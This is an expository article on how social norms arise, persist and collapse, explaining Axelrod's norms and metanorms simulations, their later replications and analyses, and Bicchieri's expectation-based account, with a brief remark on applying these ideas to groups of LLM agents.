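# How social norms arise, spread and collapse in simulated populations: Axelrod's and Bicchieri's models and their bearing on AI agents

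## Social norms, social dilemmas and simulated populations

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups, such as how people queue, what they wear to a funeral and whether they return a favour. The law doesn't require people to follow these rules, yet they often do so even when it leaves them worse off. Duelling is an extreme case, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used as an example in his 1986 article on how norms evolve.

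From the Renaissance to the nineteenth century, upper-class men in Europe answered insults with a challenge to duel. A gentleman who ignored an insult or declined a challenge risked his honour, as the economist Peyton Young (2015) recounts in *The Evolution of Social Norms*. Americans adopted the custom too. In July 1804 Aaron Burr, the vice-president, fatally shot Alexander Hamilton, the former Treasury secretary, in a duel at Weehawken, New Jersey. Hamilton thought duelling barbarous, but according to the Library of Congress (2016), refusing would have branded him a coward and cost him the respect he needed in public life.

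Laws did little to stop duelling. Young reports that nine attempts to enforce a ban in France during the nineteenth century all failed. The legislators and opinion-makers best placed to end the custom also had the most to lose by defying it. Yet by 1861 England had gone almost a decade without a duel. Young finds that other norms also stay unchanged for long periods and then shift rapidly. Foot binding, for example, lasted for centuries in China and all but disappeared within a generation.

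A theory of social norms has to explain how a rule arises when nobody decrees it, how it lasts even when it harms the people who keep it, and why it eventually gives way. Usefulness may explain why people keep promises, but it doesn't explain duelling well. Even where a norm serves some purpose, that purpose is usually not the reason it emerged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Harm doesn't reliably end a norm either, since corruption can bring a society to the brink of collapse and still survive.

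Axelrod and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a co-author of that encyclopedia entry, have each worked out a more detailed answer. Axelrod became known for studying cooperation between two self-interested players. In a 2006 retrospective on *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, he recalled having known all along that studying players in pairs could not fully explain cooperation in a whole society. His work on norms was an attempt to go further. In his simulations, norms rest on punishment and on the copying of successful strategies. In the theory Bicchieri set out in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), norms rest on what people expect of one another.

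### Two games and a second dilemma

Both accounts start from game theory, which describes a situation by listing what each person gets from every combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people separately choose to cooperate or defect. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with your own result first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
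| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 when both could have had 2. This is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if everyone cooperates. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) gives climate change and vaccine hesitancy as examples in larger groups, since everybody benefits from the common effort but each person is tempted to leave it to the rest.

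A coordination game has no such temptation in it. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each driver wants to match the other. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. The driving game has two (leaving aside drivers who pick a side at random), and the payoffs do not determine which one a country will settle on. Bicchieri argues that an existing norm of cooperation changes people's preferences so that a dilemma becomes a coordination game, with mutual cooperation as one of its equilibria.

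Real players do not always follow the equilibrium strategy. In an early experiment at the RAND Corporation, which Epstein (2023) describes in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Armen Alchian and John Williams played the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, knowing the number of rounds in advance. In theory, they should have defected throughout. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both should defect in it. Cooperating in the round before cannot change that, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. But Alchian cooperated in 68 per cent of the rounds and Williams in 78 per cent.

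Punishing defectors is an obvious way out of a social dilemma, but it usually takes time, starts a quarrel or exposes the punisher to revenge. Suppose ten people share a kitchen, and every dirty pan causes each of the other nine one unit of annoyance. A reprimand prevents one dirty pan but leaves whoever delivers it three units worse off. It spares the group nine units in total, but the person who speaks up takes on three units to avoid one. Everyone would therefore like the reprimand to happen but would prefer that someone else deliver it.

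This is second-order free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of a norm while leaving the burden of enforcing it to others. Punishment therefore does not solve the original dilemma unless something also explains why people bother to punish. Axelrod proposed a further norm against failing to punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this only moves the problem up a level, because the further norm needs enforcers too.

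### What a simulation can establish

Showing that a norm is a Nash equilibrium arguably explains why it persists, since nobody gains by breaking it alone, but it does not explain how people got there. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, made this gap the main argument for agent-based models.

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many decision-makers, the agents, follow set rules, and the group's behaviour results from their interactions. The modeller gives each agent some traits and a rule for choosing, lets the agents meet, works out what each gains or loses, and lets them adjust their behaviour. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. No agent is in charge, and agents typically differ from one another, deal mostly with their neighbours, and know only part of what is going on. Because chance usually plays a part, the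 modeller runs the simulation many times with different random numbers and counts how often each result appears.

The method goes back to models of residential segregation by Thomas Schelling and James Sakoda in 1971. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton followed with work on cooperation in 1981. The method suits the study of norms particularly well because a simulation can follow a large population through as many rounds as the modeller likes, while laboratory experiments on norms mostly involve small groups over short periods. Andrighetto and Vriens treat an online experiment of thirty days as a long one.

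A successful simulation proves that the rules its agents follow are sufficient to produce a pattern under the simulated conditions. Epstein's motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." A simulation that fails to reproduce what happened can also be informative. Epstein and colleagues simulated the Anasazi farmers of Long House Valley in Arizona, who vanished from the valley around 1300. They gave the simulated households a detailed reconstruction of the valley's soil, water and droughts, and rules that responded only to that environment. The model produced a steep fall in population around 1300, but some households always remained. On one reading, hunger alone did not empty the valley, and institutions or culture must have contributed.

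The converse of the motto is false, because a model can grow a pattern without explaining it. Epstein's example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a chunk of root, then returns to the tip, which is not how ferns grow. Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show one way something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify the way it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) places highly simplified models in the how-possibly group until someone checks them against evidence.

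This difficulty applies to norms because different mechanisms can produce the same history. A simulated population might give up duelling because its members stop punishing men who refuse, or because they come to believe that their peers no longer approve of it. A model of either mechanism would reproduce the collapse, and a graph of duels per year would not show which was at work. Choosing between the models requires evidence of what individuals believed and feared, and of how they behaved when one of those changed and the other did not.

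A more basic check is whether the result holds under small changes to the model. A modeller can vary the numbers, alter the assumptions, or rebuild the model in a different framework. If a norm appears only at one cost of punishment, or only when agents copy each other in one particular way, the result may be an artefact of those choices. At the least, it applies to a much narrower range of societies.

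### What counts as a norm

Axelrod defined norms by behaviour. On his definition, a norm exists in a given setting to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when others see them acting differently. A norm is therefore a matter of degree, and an observer can track its growth or decline by counting acts and punishments, without knowing what anyone thinks. The two counts can also diverge. In 1862, when duels had ceased in England, newspapers reported that a colonel had tried to bully a captain out of his regiment for not having fought one, so some of the punishment for refusing had outlasted the practice.

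Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow, with or without sanctions, if they expect that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

The encyclopedia entry that Bicchieri co-wrote raises several objections to definitions like Axelrod's. People often comply when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, and some norms carry no sanctions at all. A rule can also shape conduct when hardly anybody is seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving members of the Ik, a people in Uganda, hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. This evasion makes sense only if a norm of sharing still had some hold on them, though an observer counting shared meals would have found little sign of it. These are fair objections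 to the definition as a complete theory of norms, but they are weaker objections to using it as a measure in a simulation, where the agents may have no beliefs to ask about and the modeller can see everything they do.

The expectations approach makes it possible to distinguish several kinds of behavior that look alike from outside by asking what a person would do if other people changed.

Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a *habit*. Millions of people do it, but they would carry on even if they learned that their neighbours had stopped. Keeping to one side of the road is a *convention*, a shared behaviour that each person wants to follow if others do, because matching others benefits them. A British driver who gets off the ferry in Calais switches to the right at once, without needing moral encouragement.

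A *descriptive norm* is a behaviour people prefer to follow because they expect enough others to follow it. Conventions fit this definition, but so do behaviours for which matching others brings little or no direct reward. Retirement at 65 in the United States is a plausible example. In the early 1960s a change in the law made expected benefits essentially the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but Young notes that retirements continued to cluster at 65 until well into the 1990s. People seem to have treated 65 as the normal age because that was when others retired. Young calls all such regularities social norms because they share the same feedback between what the group does and what each member does. That is reasonable for studying how they spread, but it hides the difference that matters most in a social dilemma.

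Duelling was a *social norm* in Bicchieri's narrower sense. Hamilton would hardly have fought a duel just because other gentlemen did, since he gained nothing by merely doing as they did. He also had to believe that they thought a gentleman ought to fight and would think less of one who did not. When following a rule goes against self-interest, as it does in any social dilemma, expecting others to comply can even tempt someone to cheat. Something has to outweigh that temptation, and on Bicchieri's account it is normative expectations, sometimes backed by the threat of punishment.

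These distinctions were drawn for people but now matter for software too. Developers run groups of LLM agents, which are large language models that are given a written description of a situation and choose actions in it. These agents can interact over many rounds with no authority above them, which is roughly the situation Axelrod and Bicchieri set out to understand. Axelrod's definition is easy to apply to them, because logs record both conduct and punishment. Bicchieri's is harder. A model might share its winnings or keep its promises only because people often do so in the human writing it was trained on, and it might continue whatever the other agents did or approved of. Its behaviour would then be closer to a habit, such as brushing one's teeth, than to following a norm.

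## Punishing rule-breakers: Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod built the norms game, one of two simulations in his 1986 article, to find out whether a group can keep cooperating when any member may punish a defector but nobody has to. An agent that punishes loses points and gets no reward, so the agents face the same second-order free-riding as the people in the shared kitchen. They punish only as far as a built-in disposition makes them.

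### The rules

Twenty agents play, each with two traits, *boldness* and *vengefulness*. An agent defects when its chance of being seen is lower than its boldness. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Each trait has eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1), which the program stores as three bits. That makes 64 possible strategies, and each agent starts with a random one.

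In every round each agent gets one chance to defect. The program draws a number S uniformly between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if S is below its boldness. An agent with boldness 2/7 defects only when S is under about 0.29, one with boldness 1 always defects, and one with boldness 0 never does. Any of the other 19 agents that see the defection punish it with a probability equal to their own vengefulness.

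| Event | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Temptation (T) | The defector gains 3 |
| Hurt (H) | Each of the other 19 agents loses 1 |
| Punishment (P) | The defector loses 9 for each agent that punishes it |
| Enforcement (E) | A punisher loses 2 for each punishment |

Cooperating leaves all scores unchanged, so everyone gets 0 if all agents cooperate. If everyone defects and nobody punishes, each agent gains 3 from its own defection and loses 19 to the others' defections, for a total of −16 per round.

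A generation lasts four rounds. Axelrod illustrated the scoring with an agent called Lee, who defected once in a generation, gaining 3 points, and was punished once, losing 9. The other agents defected in 36 of their 76 opportunities, and each defection took 1 point from Lee. Lee punished nine of those defections, losing 2 points each time. Lee's total was 3 − 9 − 36 − 18 = −60. Lee lost 18 points by enforcing the norm, three times the net loss of 6 from breaking it.

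Whether Lee's strategy survives depends on how the other agents scored. At the end of each generation, the program calculates the average score and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Agents at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of their strategy, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. In a human group, this would correspond to people imitating those who do well. Each copied bit then has a 1 per cent chance of flipping. With six bits in each of 20 agents, that averages slightly more than one mutation per generation.

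These rules do not always produce exactly 20 copies, and Axelrod did not explain how he kept the population constant. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) and *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) later rebuilt the game, and both added or removed agents at random to keep it constant.

### Three outcomes from one process

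Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three quite different results. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten runs of the same length and found the same three results.

| State after 100 generations | Axelrod, 5 runs | Mahmoud and colleagues, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low boldness, high vengefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Low boldness, low vengefulness | 2 | 7 |
| High boldness, low vengefulness | 2 | 2 |

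Defections are rare in both low-boldness states, but Axelrod's definition of a norm also counts punishment. Where vengefulness is low too, an agent that stopped cooperating would face little punishment, so a low defection count alone doesn't show that the norm is healthy.

The results look less puzzling once one follows the two traits over time, because the three states are stages of a single process.

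Boldness falls at first. Strategies start out random, so average vengefulness begins at about a half. When an agent always defects, nine or ten others see each defection on average, and about half of them punish it. The agent gains 3 points per defection and can expect to lose about 43. Such agents soon score far below the average and leave no copies.

Then vengefulness decays. Punishers lose points for every defection they punish, while agents that let defectors go avoid this loss and benefit just as much from the fall in boldness. The lenient agents therefore score slightly better, and their strategies spread. The decay is slow because few defections are left to punish. In the one run by Mahmoud and colleagues that ended with high vengefulness, selection had removed the bold agents and left only vengeful ones, so no lenient strategy remained to spread.

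Finally, boldness returns. In one of their runs, both traits had been low for some time when, around the 60th generation, a mutation made one agent much bolder. Average boldness shot up to 1 and stayed there. The rise is this fast because of the payoffs. Suppose an agent that always defects appears in a population where nobody else defects and nobody punishes. Over four rounds it scores 12 and every other agent scores −4. It leaves two copies, which in turn leave two each. Once defectors make up more than half of the population, the remaining cooperators score more than a standard deviation below the average and leave no copies. Without further mutations, the defectors take over in about six generations.

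Axelrod concluded that the game would spend most of its time in this last state, with high boldness and hardly any vengefulness. His evidence was weak, since only two of his five short runs had ended there. The support for his conclusion now comes from later work.

### Why collapse is stable

Galan and Izquierdo began with the payoff an agent can expect in one round. Call its boldness b and its vengefulness v. With Axelrod's numbers the formula is:

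expected payoff = 3b − X − vY − 4.5b²Z

Here X is the sum of the other agents' boldness, Y is the sum of the squares of their boldness, and Z is the sum of their vengefulness.

S is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an agent with boldness b defects with probability b. It gains 3 each time it defects and loses 1 each time another agent does, which gives the first two terms. The squares come from the chance of being seen. An agent defects only when S is below b, and in those cases S averages b/2. The probability that it defects and a particular other agent sees it is b × b/2, or b²/2. Multiplying this by the 9 points lost to a punishment gives the 4.5 in the last term. In the third term, the 2 points a punisher loses cancel the 1/2.

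Suppose all agents have the same boldness B and the same vengefulness V, and one of them becomes slightly bolder. As its boldness rises, its payoff changes at a rate of 3 − 171BV, because it gains more from temptation but has 19 potential punishers. Every other agent's payoff changes at a rate of −1 − 2BV, because the extra defections hurt it and sometimes lead it to punish, which also lowers its payoff. The difference between the bolder agent's payoff and each other agent's therefore changes at a rate of 4 − 169BV, so extra boldness is an advantage whenever BV is less than 4/169, or about 0.024.

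At the start of a typical run, B and V are both around 0.5, so their product is 0.25 and boldness falls steeply. If V drops to 0.1, greater boldness is an advantage again whenever B is below about 0.24. If V drops below 0.024, greater boldness is always an advantage.

An agent that becomes slightly more vengeful loses points at a rate of 19B², because it has 19 others to punish, while each of the others loses only 4.5B² from its punishments. The punisher falls behind at a rate of 14.5B², so vengefulness is a disadvantage whenever there is any boldness. Each punishment takes 4.5 times as many points from the defector as from the punisher, but the punisher loses points for every punishment and each defector only for its own. The disadvantage therefore depends on group size. With the same payoffs and five or fewer identical agents, the punisher would lose fewer points than the others.

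To find out where this process can stop, Galan and Izquierdo defined an evolutionarily stable state. A state here means a complete list of every agent's boldness and vengefulness. It is evolutionarily stable if it meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same expected payoff, so selection does not favour any of them.
2. Any single agent that changes its strategy gets a strictly lower expected payoff than every other agent.
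3. After such a change, the other agents still have the same expected payoff as one another, so the mutant does not give some of them an advantage over the rest.

Vengefulness can decline by chance even in a population with no boldness and full vengefulness, the obvious candidate for a stable norm. Everybody there scores 0, as the definition requires. An agent that loses its vengefulness also scores 0, because there is nobody to punish. Selection therefore doesn't favour vengeful agents, and the non-vengeful strategy can spread.

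Galan and Izquierdo let boldness and vengefulness take any value between 0 and 1, and proved that only one state meets all three conditions, in which every agent has full boldness and no vengefulness. Each agent then gets −16 per round. If one agent stops defecting, it gets −19 while the others improve to −15. If it keeps defecting but punishes every defection it sees, it gets −35 and the others get −20.5. A lone reformer scores less than the others either way, although every agent would gain 16 points per round if all of them reformed together.

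### Doing well and doing better than others

Stability here is a different condition from Nash equilibrium, which depends on absolute payoffs, whereas selection in the norms game depends on relative ones. An agent's strategy spreads if the agent scores well above the average, so lowering other agents' scores can help it spread, just as raising its own score can.

An example from Galan and Izquierdo shows the difference. In a population of twenty, eighteen agents never defect, two always defect, and none punish. In each round the two defectors can expect 2 points each (3 for defecting, minus 1 for the other's defection), and the cooperators get −2. If one defector becomes fully vengeful, it punishes the other's defection whenever it sees it, which is half the time on average. Its own expected payoff falls from 2 to 1, so a player maximising its own points, as Nash equilibrium assumes, would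 not make the change. But the other defector's payoff falls to −2.5, so the vengeful defector is now the only top scorer and selection favours the change.

The example also shows that vengefulness can be an advantage when agents differ, although it never is when all agents are identical and have some boldness. The advantage is rare because it arises only when there are few defectors to punish.

Boldness shows the same divergence on a smaller scale. In a population of identical agents, a slight increase in boldness reduces an agent's own payoff once B times V exceeds 3/171, or about 0.018. Selection still favours the bolder agent until the product reaches 0.024, because the other agents lose more points than it does.

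Total collapse is both a Nash equilibrium and an evolutionarily stable state, because an agent in that state would lose points by defecting less or by punishing more. The reproduction rule doesn't help a population leave it. The program compares agents only with others in the same population, so agents that all score −64 over a generation leave as many copies as agents that all score 0. A collapsed group might lose out to a cooperative one if several groups competed, but the norms game has only one group.

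### A million generations

The proof covers a simplified version of the game that uses continuous traits and expected payoffs instead of actual ones. In the full game, each trait has eight levels and much depends on chance. Galan and Izquierdo therefore also ran the full game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations, and recorded what share of the runs had reached norm establishment or norm collapse at each point.

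This requires a cut-off for each state. In a later study of the same kind of game, *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) counted a norm as collapsed when average boldness was at least 6/7 and average vengefulness at most 1/7, and as established when average boldness was at most 1/7 and average vengefulness at least 6/7. These criteria are demanding, and a population with low boldness and low vengefulness meets neither.

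The norm almost always collapsed in Galan and Izquierdo's long runs. Results varied much more in the first few hundred generations, so it isn't surprising that Axelrod found three different outcomes when he stopped after 100. His conclusion was right, but his data could not establish it, and the computing power needed to do better did not exist in 1986.

Mahmoud and colleagues got the same result from a separate program, with all ten of their million-generation runs ending in collapse. By their description, mutations were rarer in their version. Each copied agent had a 1 per cent chance of having one bit flipped, whereas Galan and Izquierdo gave every bit its own 1 per cent chance. The collapse evidently does not depend on this difference in mutation.

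The long-run outcome does not depend on the starting population either. The game has 64²⁰ possible states, about 10³⁶, if we track which agent has which strategy. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a mathematical note on the game, explains that mutation can turn any state into any other in a single generation, though most such jumps are unlikely. In such a process, the share of time spent in each state eventually settles at a fixed value, whatever the starting point. Without mutation, the starting population would matter a lot, because a population of agents with identical strategies could never change again.

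For the same reason, the collapse is never strictly permanent. A sufficiently long run will visit every state again, including the cooperative ones, but cooperative episodes are very rare. A single vengeful mutant in a collapsed population has 19 defectors to punish and nobody to share the resulting loss of payoff, so several agents would have to become vengeful at about the same time for cooperation to return.

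How much the long run matters for real groups depends on how much time a generation represents, which the game does not specify. If people revise their behaviour every day, 100 generations are about three months and a million are more than 2,700 years. A norm that eventually collapses in the model might then outlast the group that keeps it. If agents revise their behaviour many times a minute, as software can, they may reach the millionth generation within months.

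## Punishing those who do not punish: the metanorms game

Vengefulness decays in the norms game because agents that punish defectors score lower than agents that let them go. Axelrod's second simulation, the metanorms game, adds a penalty for letting them go. A metanorm is a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a violation. In the shared kitchen, it would mean telling off both the flatmate who left the dirty pan and the one who noticed it and kept quiet.

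### One extra step

The metanorms game adds a step to the norms game, in which agents may punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. Suppose an agent called Kim defects when S, the chance that any given agent will see it, is 0.4. If another agent, Lee, sees the defection and does nothing, each of the other 18 agents has a 40 per cent chance of noticing Lee's inaction and may then punish Lee. Like an ordinary punishment, this metapunishment takes 9 points from its target and 2 from the punisher. If the other agents all have a vengefulness of 0.5, Lee can expect 18 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.6 metapunishments. Lee would lose about 32 points as a result, compared with 2 for punishing Kim.

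Each agent has a single vengefulness value for both kinds of punishment, so an agent that punishes half of the defections it sees also punishes half of the bystanders it sees doing nothing. No one punishes an agent that ignores Lee's inaction. The agents that punish Lee need not have seen Kim defect. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it requires agents to know about violations they never observed.

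The penalties are far larger than the gain from defecting. An agent can gain at most 3 points per round by defecting, but it loses 171 if all 19 others see and punish it. An agent that sees all 19 others defect and punishes none of them can receive 18 metapunishments for each defection, or 342 in total, and lose 3,078 points in one round.

### Five short runs and a thousand long ones

Axelrod again ran the simulation five times for 100 generations, and this time the norm took hold in all five. Boldness fell as before, but lenient agents now scored badly too, so vengefulness rose. Mahmoud and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment. Axelrod made his conclusion conditional on the population starting with enough vengefulness.

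Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, so Axelrod's result was not due to chance. But the norm collapsed in more runs as time went on, and by the end nearly 70 per cent were in a state of collapse, according to Mahmoud and colleagues. The share levelled off there because populations sometimes recovered.

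Adding the metanorm therefore delays collapse by hundreds of thousands of generations in these runs. Whether it can prevent collapse indefinitely depends on what keeps vengefulness high once hardly anybody defects.

### The boldness at which the norm can rest

If every agent is fully vengeful, an agent that defects gains 3 points and can expect 19S punishments of 9 points each, so its expected payoff is 3 − 171S. Each of the others loses 1 point from the defection and 2 more if it sees and punishes it, for an expected payoff of −1 − 2S. No metapunishments follow, because every agent that sees the defection punishes it.

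Selection depends on relative scores, so what matters is whether the defector does better than the others:

3 − 171S > −1 − 2S, which means S < 4/169, or about 0.024.

An agent with a boldness of 4/169 takes exactly the opportunities to defect that put it ahead. A bolder agent would also take some that put it behind, and a more cautious one would miss some that would have put it ahead.

At this level of boldness, an agent that sees a defection does only slightly better by punishing it than by letting it pass. The agent loses 2 points if it punishes, and can expect to lose 9 × 18 × S = 162S points if it doesn't. Among the defections that agents see at this level, S averages two-thirds of 4/169, because agents see a larger share of the more visible defections. Letting one pass therefore loses an agent about 2.6 points on average.

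Galan and Izquierdo proved that, with continuous traits, the game has exactly two evolutionarily stable states. In one, all agents have full vengefulness and a boldness of 4/169. In the other, the norm collapses completely, as in the norms game, and all agents have full boldness and no vengefulness.

They also note that the first state is not a Nash equilibrium. A player maximising its own points would defect only when 3 − 171S is positive, or S is below about 0.018. If everyone were that cautious, a player would lose 1.9 points on average by letting a defection pass, but 2 points by punishing it. Players who cared only about their own totals would therefore start to let defections pass. The norm survives because selection rewards agents for getting ahead of others, even at some loss to themselves, and this keeps boldness slightly higher, at 4/169.

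### Why the starting level of vengefulness matters

The same kind of calculation shows how much vengefulness is enough. In the norms game, an agent in a population of identical agents that became slightly more vengeful fell behind the others at a rate of 14.5B², where B is the population's boldness. In the metanorms game it also avoids metapunishment, at a rate of 1,026B³V, where V is the population's vengefulness. The 1,026 comes from 19 possible defectors, 18 possible watchers, a penalty of 9, and a chance of B³/3 that a particular agent defects, a second sees it and a third sees the second do nothing. The agent also has to pay for the extra metapunishments it hands out, and the other agents' scores change a little. Taking everything together, extra vengefulness is an advantage when

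B × (1,188V − 174) > 14.5.

| Vengefulness of the population | Boldness above which extra vengefulness is an advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.15 | None |

A random starting population has an average boldness and vengefulness of about a half, which is well inside the region where vengefulness grows, so it is unsurprising that all five of Axelrod's runs succeeded. A population of identical agents that started with a vengefulness of 0.15 would head for collapse at any level of boldness, because agents would punish bystanders too rarely to make punishing defectors worthwhile.

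In the long run the starting point stops mattering, as it does in the norms game.

### How a norm fails for lack of violations

The table also shows how a population can leave the cooperative state. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when S is tiny. An agent that sees such a defection can safely ignore it, because others are just as unlikely to notice its inaction. Lenient agents then do slightly better than vengeful ones, and their strategies spread. As vengefulness falls, metapunishment becomes rarer, so boldness must rise further before vengeful agents do better again. If it does not rise soon enough, vengefulness keeps falling until defecting is safe.

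This happens in the continuous version of the game. In the simulation, agents can't have a boldness of 4/169, because the lowest positive value available is 1/7 (about 0.14), which is six times as high. In a fully vengeful population, an agent with a boldness of 1/7 loses about 9 points on average each time it defects, while each of the others loses about 1. Selection removes such agents, and boldness drops to zero.

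As in the norms game, selection doesn't favour vengeful agents over lenient ones when boldness is zero. Chance then determines which strategies get copied, so average vengefulness rises and falls at random, a process known as drift.

Mutation occasionally produces a bold player. Even a mutant with a boldness of only 1/7 defects visibly enough to make vengefulness an advantage, provided that the others' vengefulness is still above about a quarter, so a defector that appears in time helps to restore the norm. If vengefulness has already drifted below that level when a bold mutant appears, the mutant prospers and its strategy takes over.

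Metanorms protect an established norm, but once it has collapsed they make it harder to restore, because they put the first few reformers at a much greater disadvantage. In a fully collapsed population of the norms game, a lone agent that starts to punish every defection it sees loses 19 points per round by doing so, while each of the others loses 4.5. In the metanorms game, the agent also punishes everyone it sees letting defections pass, and it loses 247 points per round while each of the others loses 58.5.

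### What to do with a tie

If drift causes the collapse, the result should depend on how the program reproduces agents that all have the same score. The standard deviation of their scores is then zero, so under Axelrod's rule every agent qualifies both for two copies and for none. In that case, Galan and Izquierdo's program copied every agent twice and then deleted half of the copies at random. They warned in a note that another choice could change the long-run results significantly.

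In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) copied each agent once when all scores were equal. After a million generations, the norm had collapsed in only 128 of their 1,000 runs.

They illustrate the difference with one generation under the double-copying rule. Five agents had a vengefulness of 0, four had about 0.8 and eleven had 1. After copying and random deletion, the groups numbered eight, five and seven. Average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55, although nobody had defected and all the agents had the same score. With single copying, only mutation could have changed the average.

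Their program also had fewer mutations than Galan and Izquierdo's, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since Galan and Izquierdo found that fewer mutations brought collapse sooner. The 13 per cent may not be final, because with so little drift, a million generations could be too short for the share of collapsed runs to settle.

The choice of rule determines whether the metanorm usually fails within a million generations or usually survives. This is uncomfortable, because nobody would defend either rule as a claim about how people imitate one another when they're all doing equally well.

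The choice of selection rule matters in the same way. Galan and Izquierdo tried three alternatives, all of which favour successful strategies:

- *Random tournament:* the program picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score, 20 times over.
- *Roulette wheel:* each agent's chance of leaving a copy is proportional to how far its score exceeds the lowest score.
- *Average selection:* agents at or above the average leave two copies and the others leave none, with random additions or deletions to keep the population at 20.

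The results differed substantially. With random tournaments the norm collapsed quickly, and in the long run the population was almost certain to be in a collapsed state. All three rules involve more chance than Axelrod's, so vengefulness can drift further before a defection occurs. Axelrod's idea was that people copy those who do well, and the three rules fit it as well as his own does. His conclusion about metanorms therefore depends on a more specific assumption about imitation, which he gave no reason to accept.

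### Why more temptation can help

Mutation weakens an established norm by producing lenient agents, but it also helps sustain the norm by producing defectors, which make selection favour vengefulness again. Galan and Izquierdo reduced the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001 per bit, or from slightly more than one mutation per generation to about one every eight generations. The norm then collapsed much sooner, in about 25,000 generations instead of 300,000 by Mahmoud and colleagues' reading, because fewer defectors appeared to interrupt the drift in vengefulness. It also recovered less often.

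Mahmoud and colleagues then did 1,000 runs of a million generations at each of two lower mutation rates. In their program, the rate is the chance that a copied agent has one bit changed, so the expected number of mutations per run, shown below, is the rate times 20 agents times a million generations.

| Mutation rate | Expected mutations per run | Runs ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200,000 | 13% |
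| 0.001 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0% |

In a smaller set of experiments, with ten runs at each mutation rate, collapse was most common at a rate of about 0.005, occurring in eight of the ten runs. The researchers could not explain the pattern. The absence of collapse at the lowest rate is weak evidence of stability, because those populations had only a hundredth as many mutations as the ones at 0.01, and a collapse cannot start without a bold mutant.

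Removing mutation altogether didn't guarantee a healthy norm either. Vengefulness stayed high in almost all runs, but in some of them boldness was high as well, so agents kept defecting and punishing one another. This happened when the most vengeful agents in the starting population were also bold, and running the game for longer didn't change the outcome.

Galan and Izquierdo's oddest finding came from increasing the temptation to defect, which one would expect to weaken the norm. When they raised the gain from a defection from 3 to 10 and left the other payoffs alone, the norm took hold in almost all of their runs and was still there after 200,000 generations. Reducing the punishment for defecting had much the same effect.

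This follows from the earlier comparison. With a temptation of 10, the defector's payoff is 10 − 171S, which is better than the others' when S is below 11/169, or about 0.065. The stable level of boldness is therefore nearly three times as high as before, and the defections that occur are easier to see. At full vengefulness, an agent that leaves one unpunished now loses an average of about 7 points instead of 2.6. An agent that punishes still loses 2 points, so punishing is better by about 5 points instead of 0.6.

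Even 0.065 is less than the boldness of 1/7 that the simulated agents need to defect at all, but the higher temptation helps there too. With Axelrod's payoffs, a mutant with a boldness of 1/7 outscores the others only once average vengefulness has drifted down to about 0.36, not far above the level from which it cannot recover. With a temptation of 10, the mutant outscores them as soon as vengefulness drops to about 0.92. Defections then return while almost everyone is still willing to punish them, and selection pushes vengefulness back up.

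Galan and Izquierdo suggest that, where metanorms exist, it may be easier to enforce norms that people have stronger reasons to break. This makes some sense because the norm survives alongside a little defection, which keeps agents willing to punish. In the continuous version of the game, agents with the stable boldness of 0.065 still defect at about one opportunity in fifteen.

Other researchers have added defectors on purpose. Yamamoto, Okada and Ogawa (2012), in *Effect of defectors for cooperation*, simulated 100 agents, each linked to about 20 others. After each generation they replaced the lowest-scoring agents with newcomers, either "good" ones that never defected or "bad" ones that always did. With one newcomer per generation, cooperation failed if the newcomer was good and remained high if it was bad. With four newcomers, one bad agent was too few, two worked best, and three or four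 worked somewhat less well. The researchers call this a social vaccine, because a little defection keeps the population's vengefulness high. Yamamoto and Okada (2016), in *How to keep punishment to maintain cooperation*, supported the idea with a mathematical analysis and further simulations.

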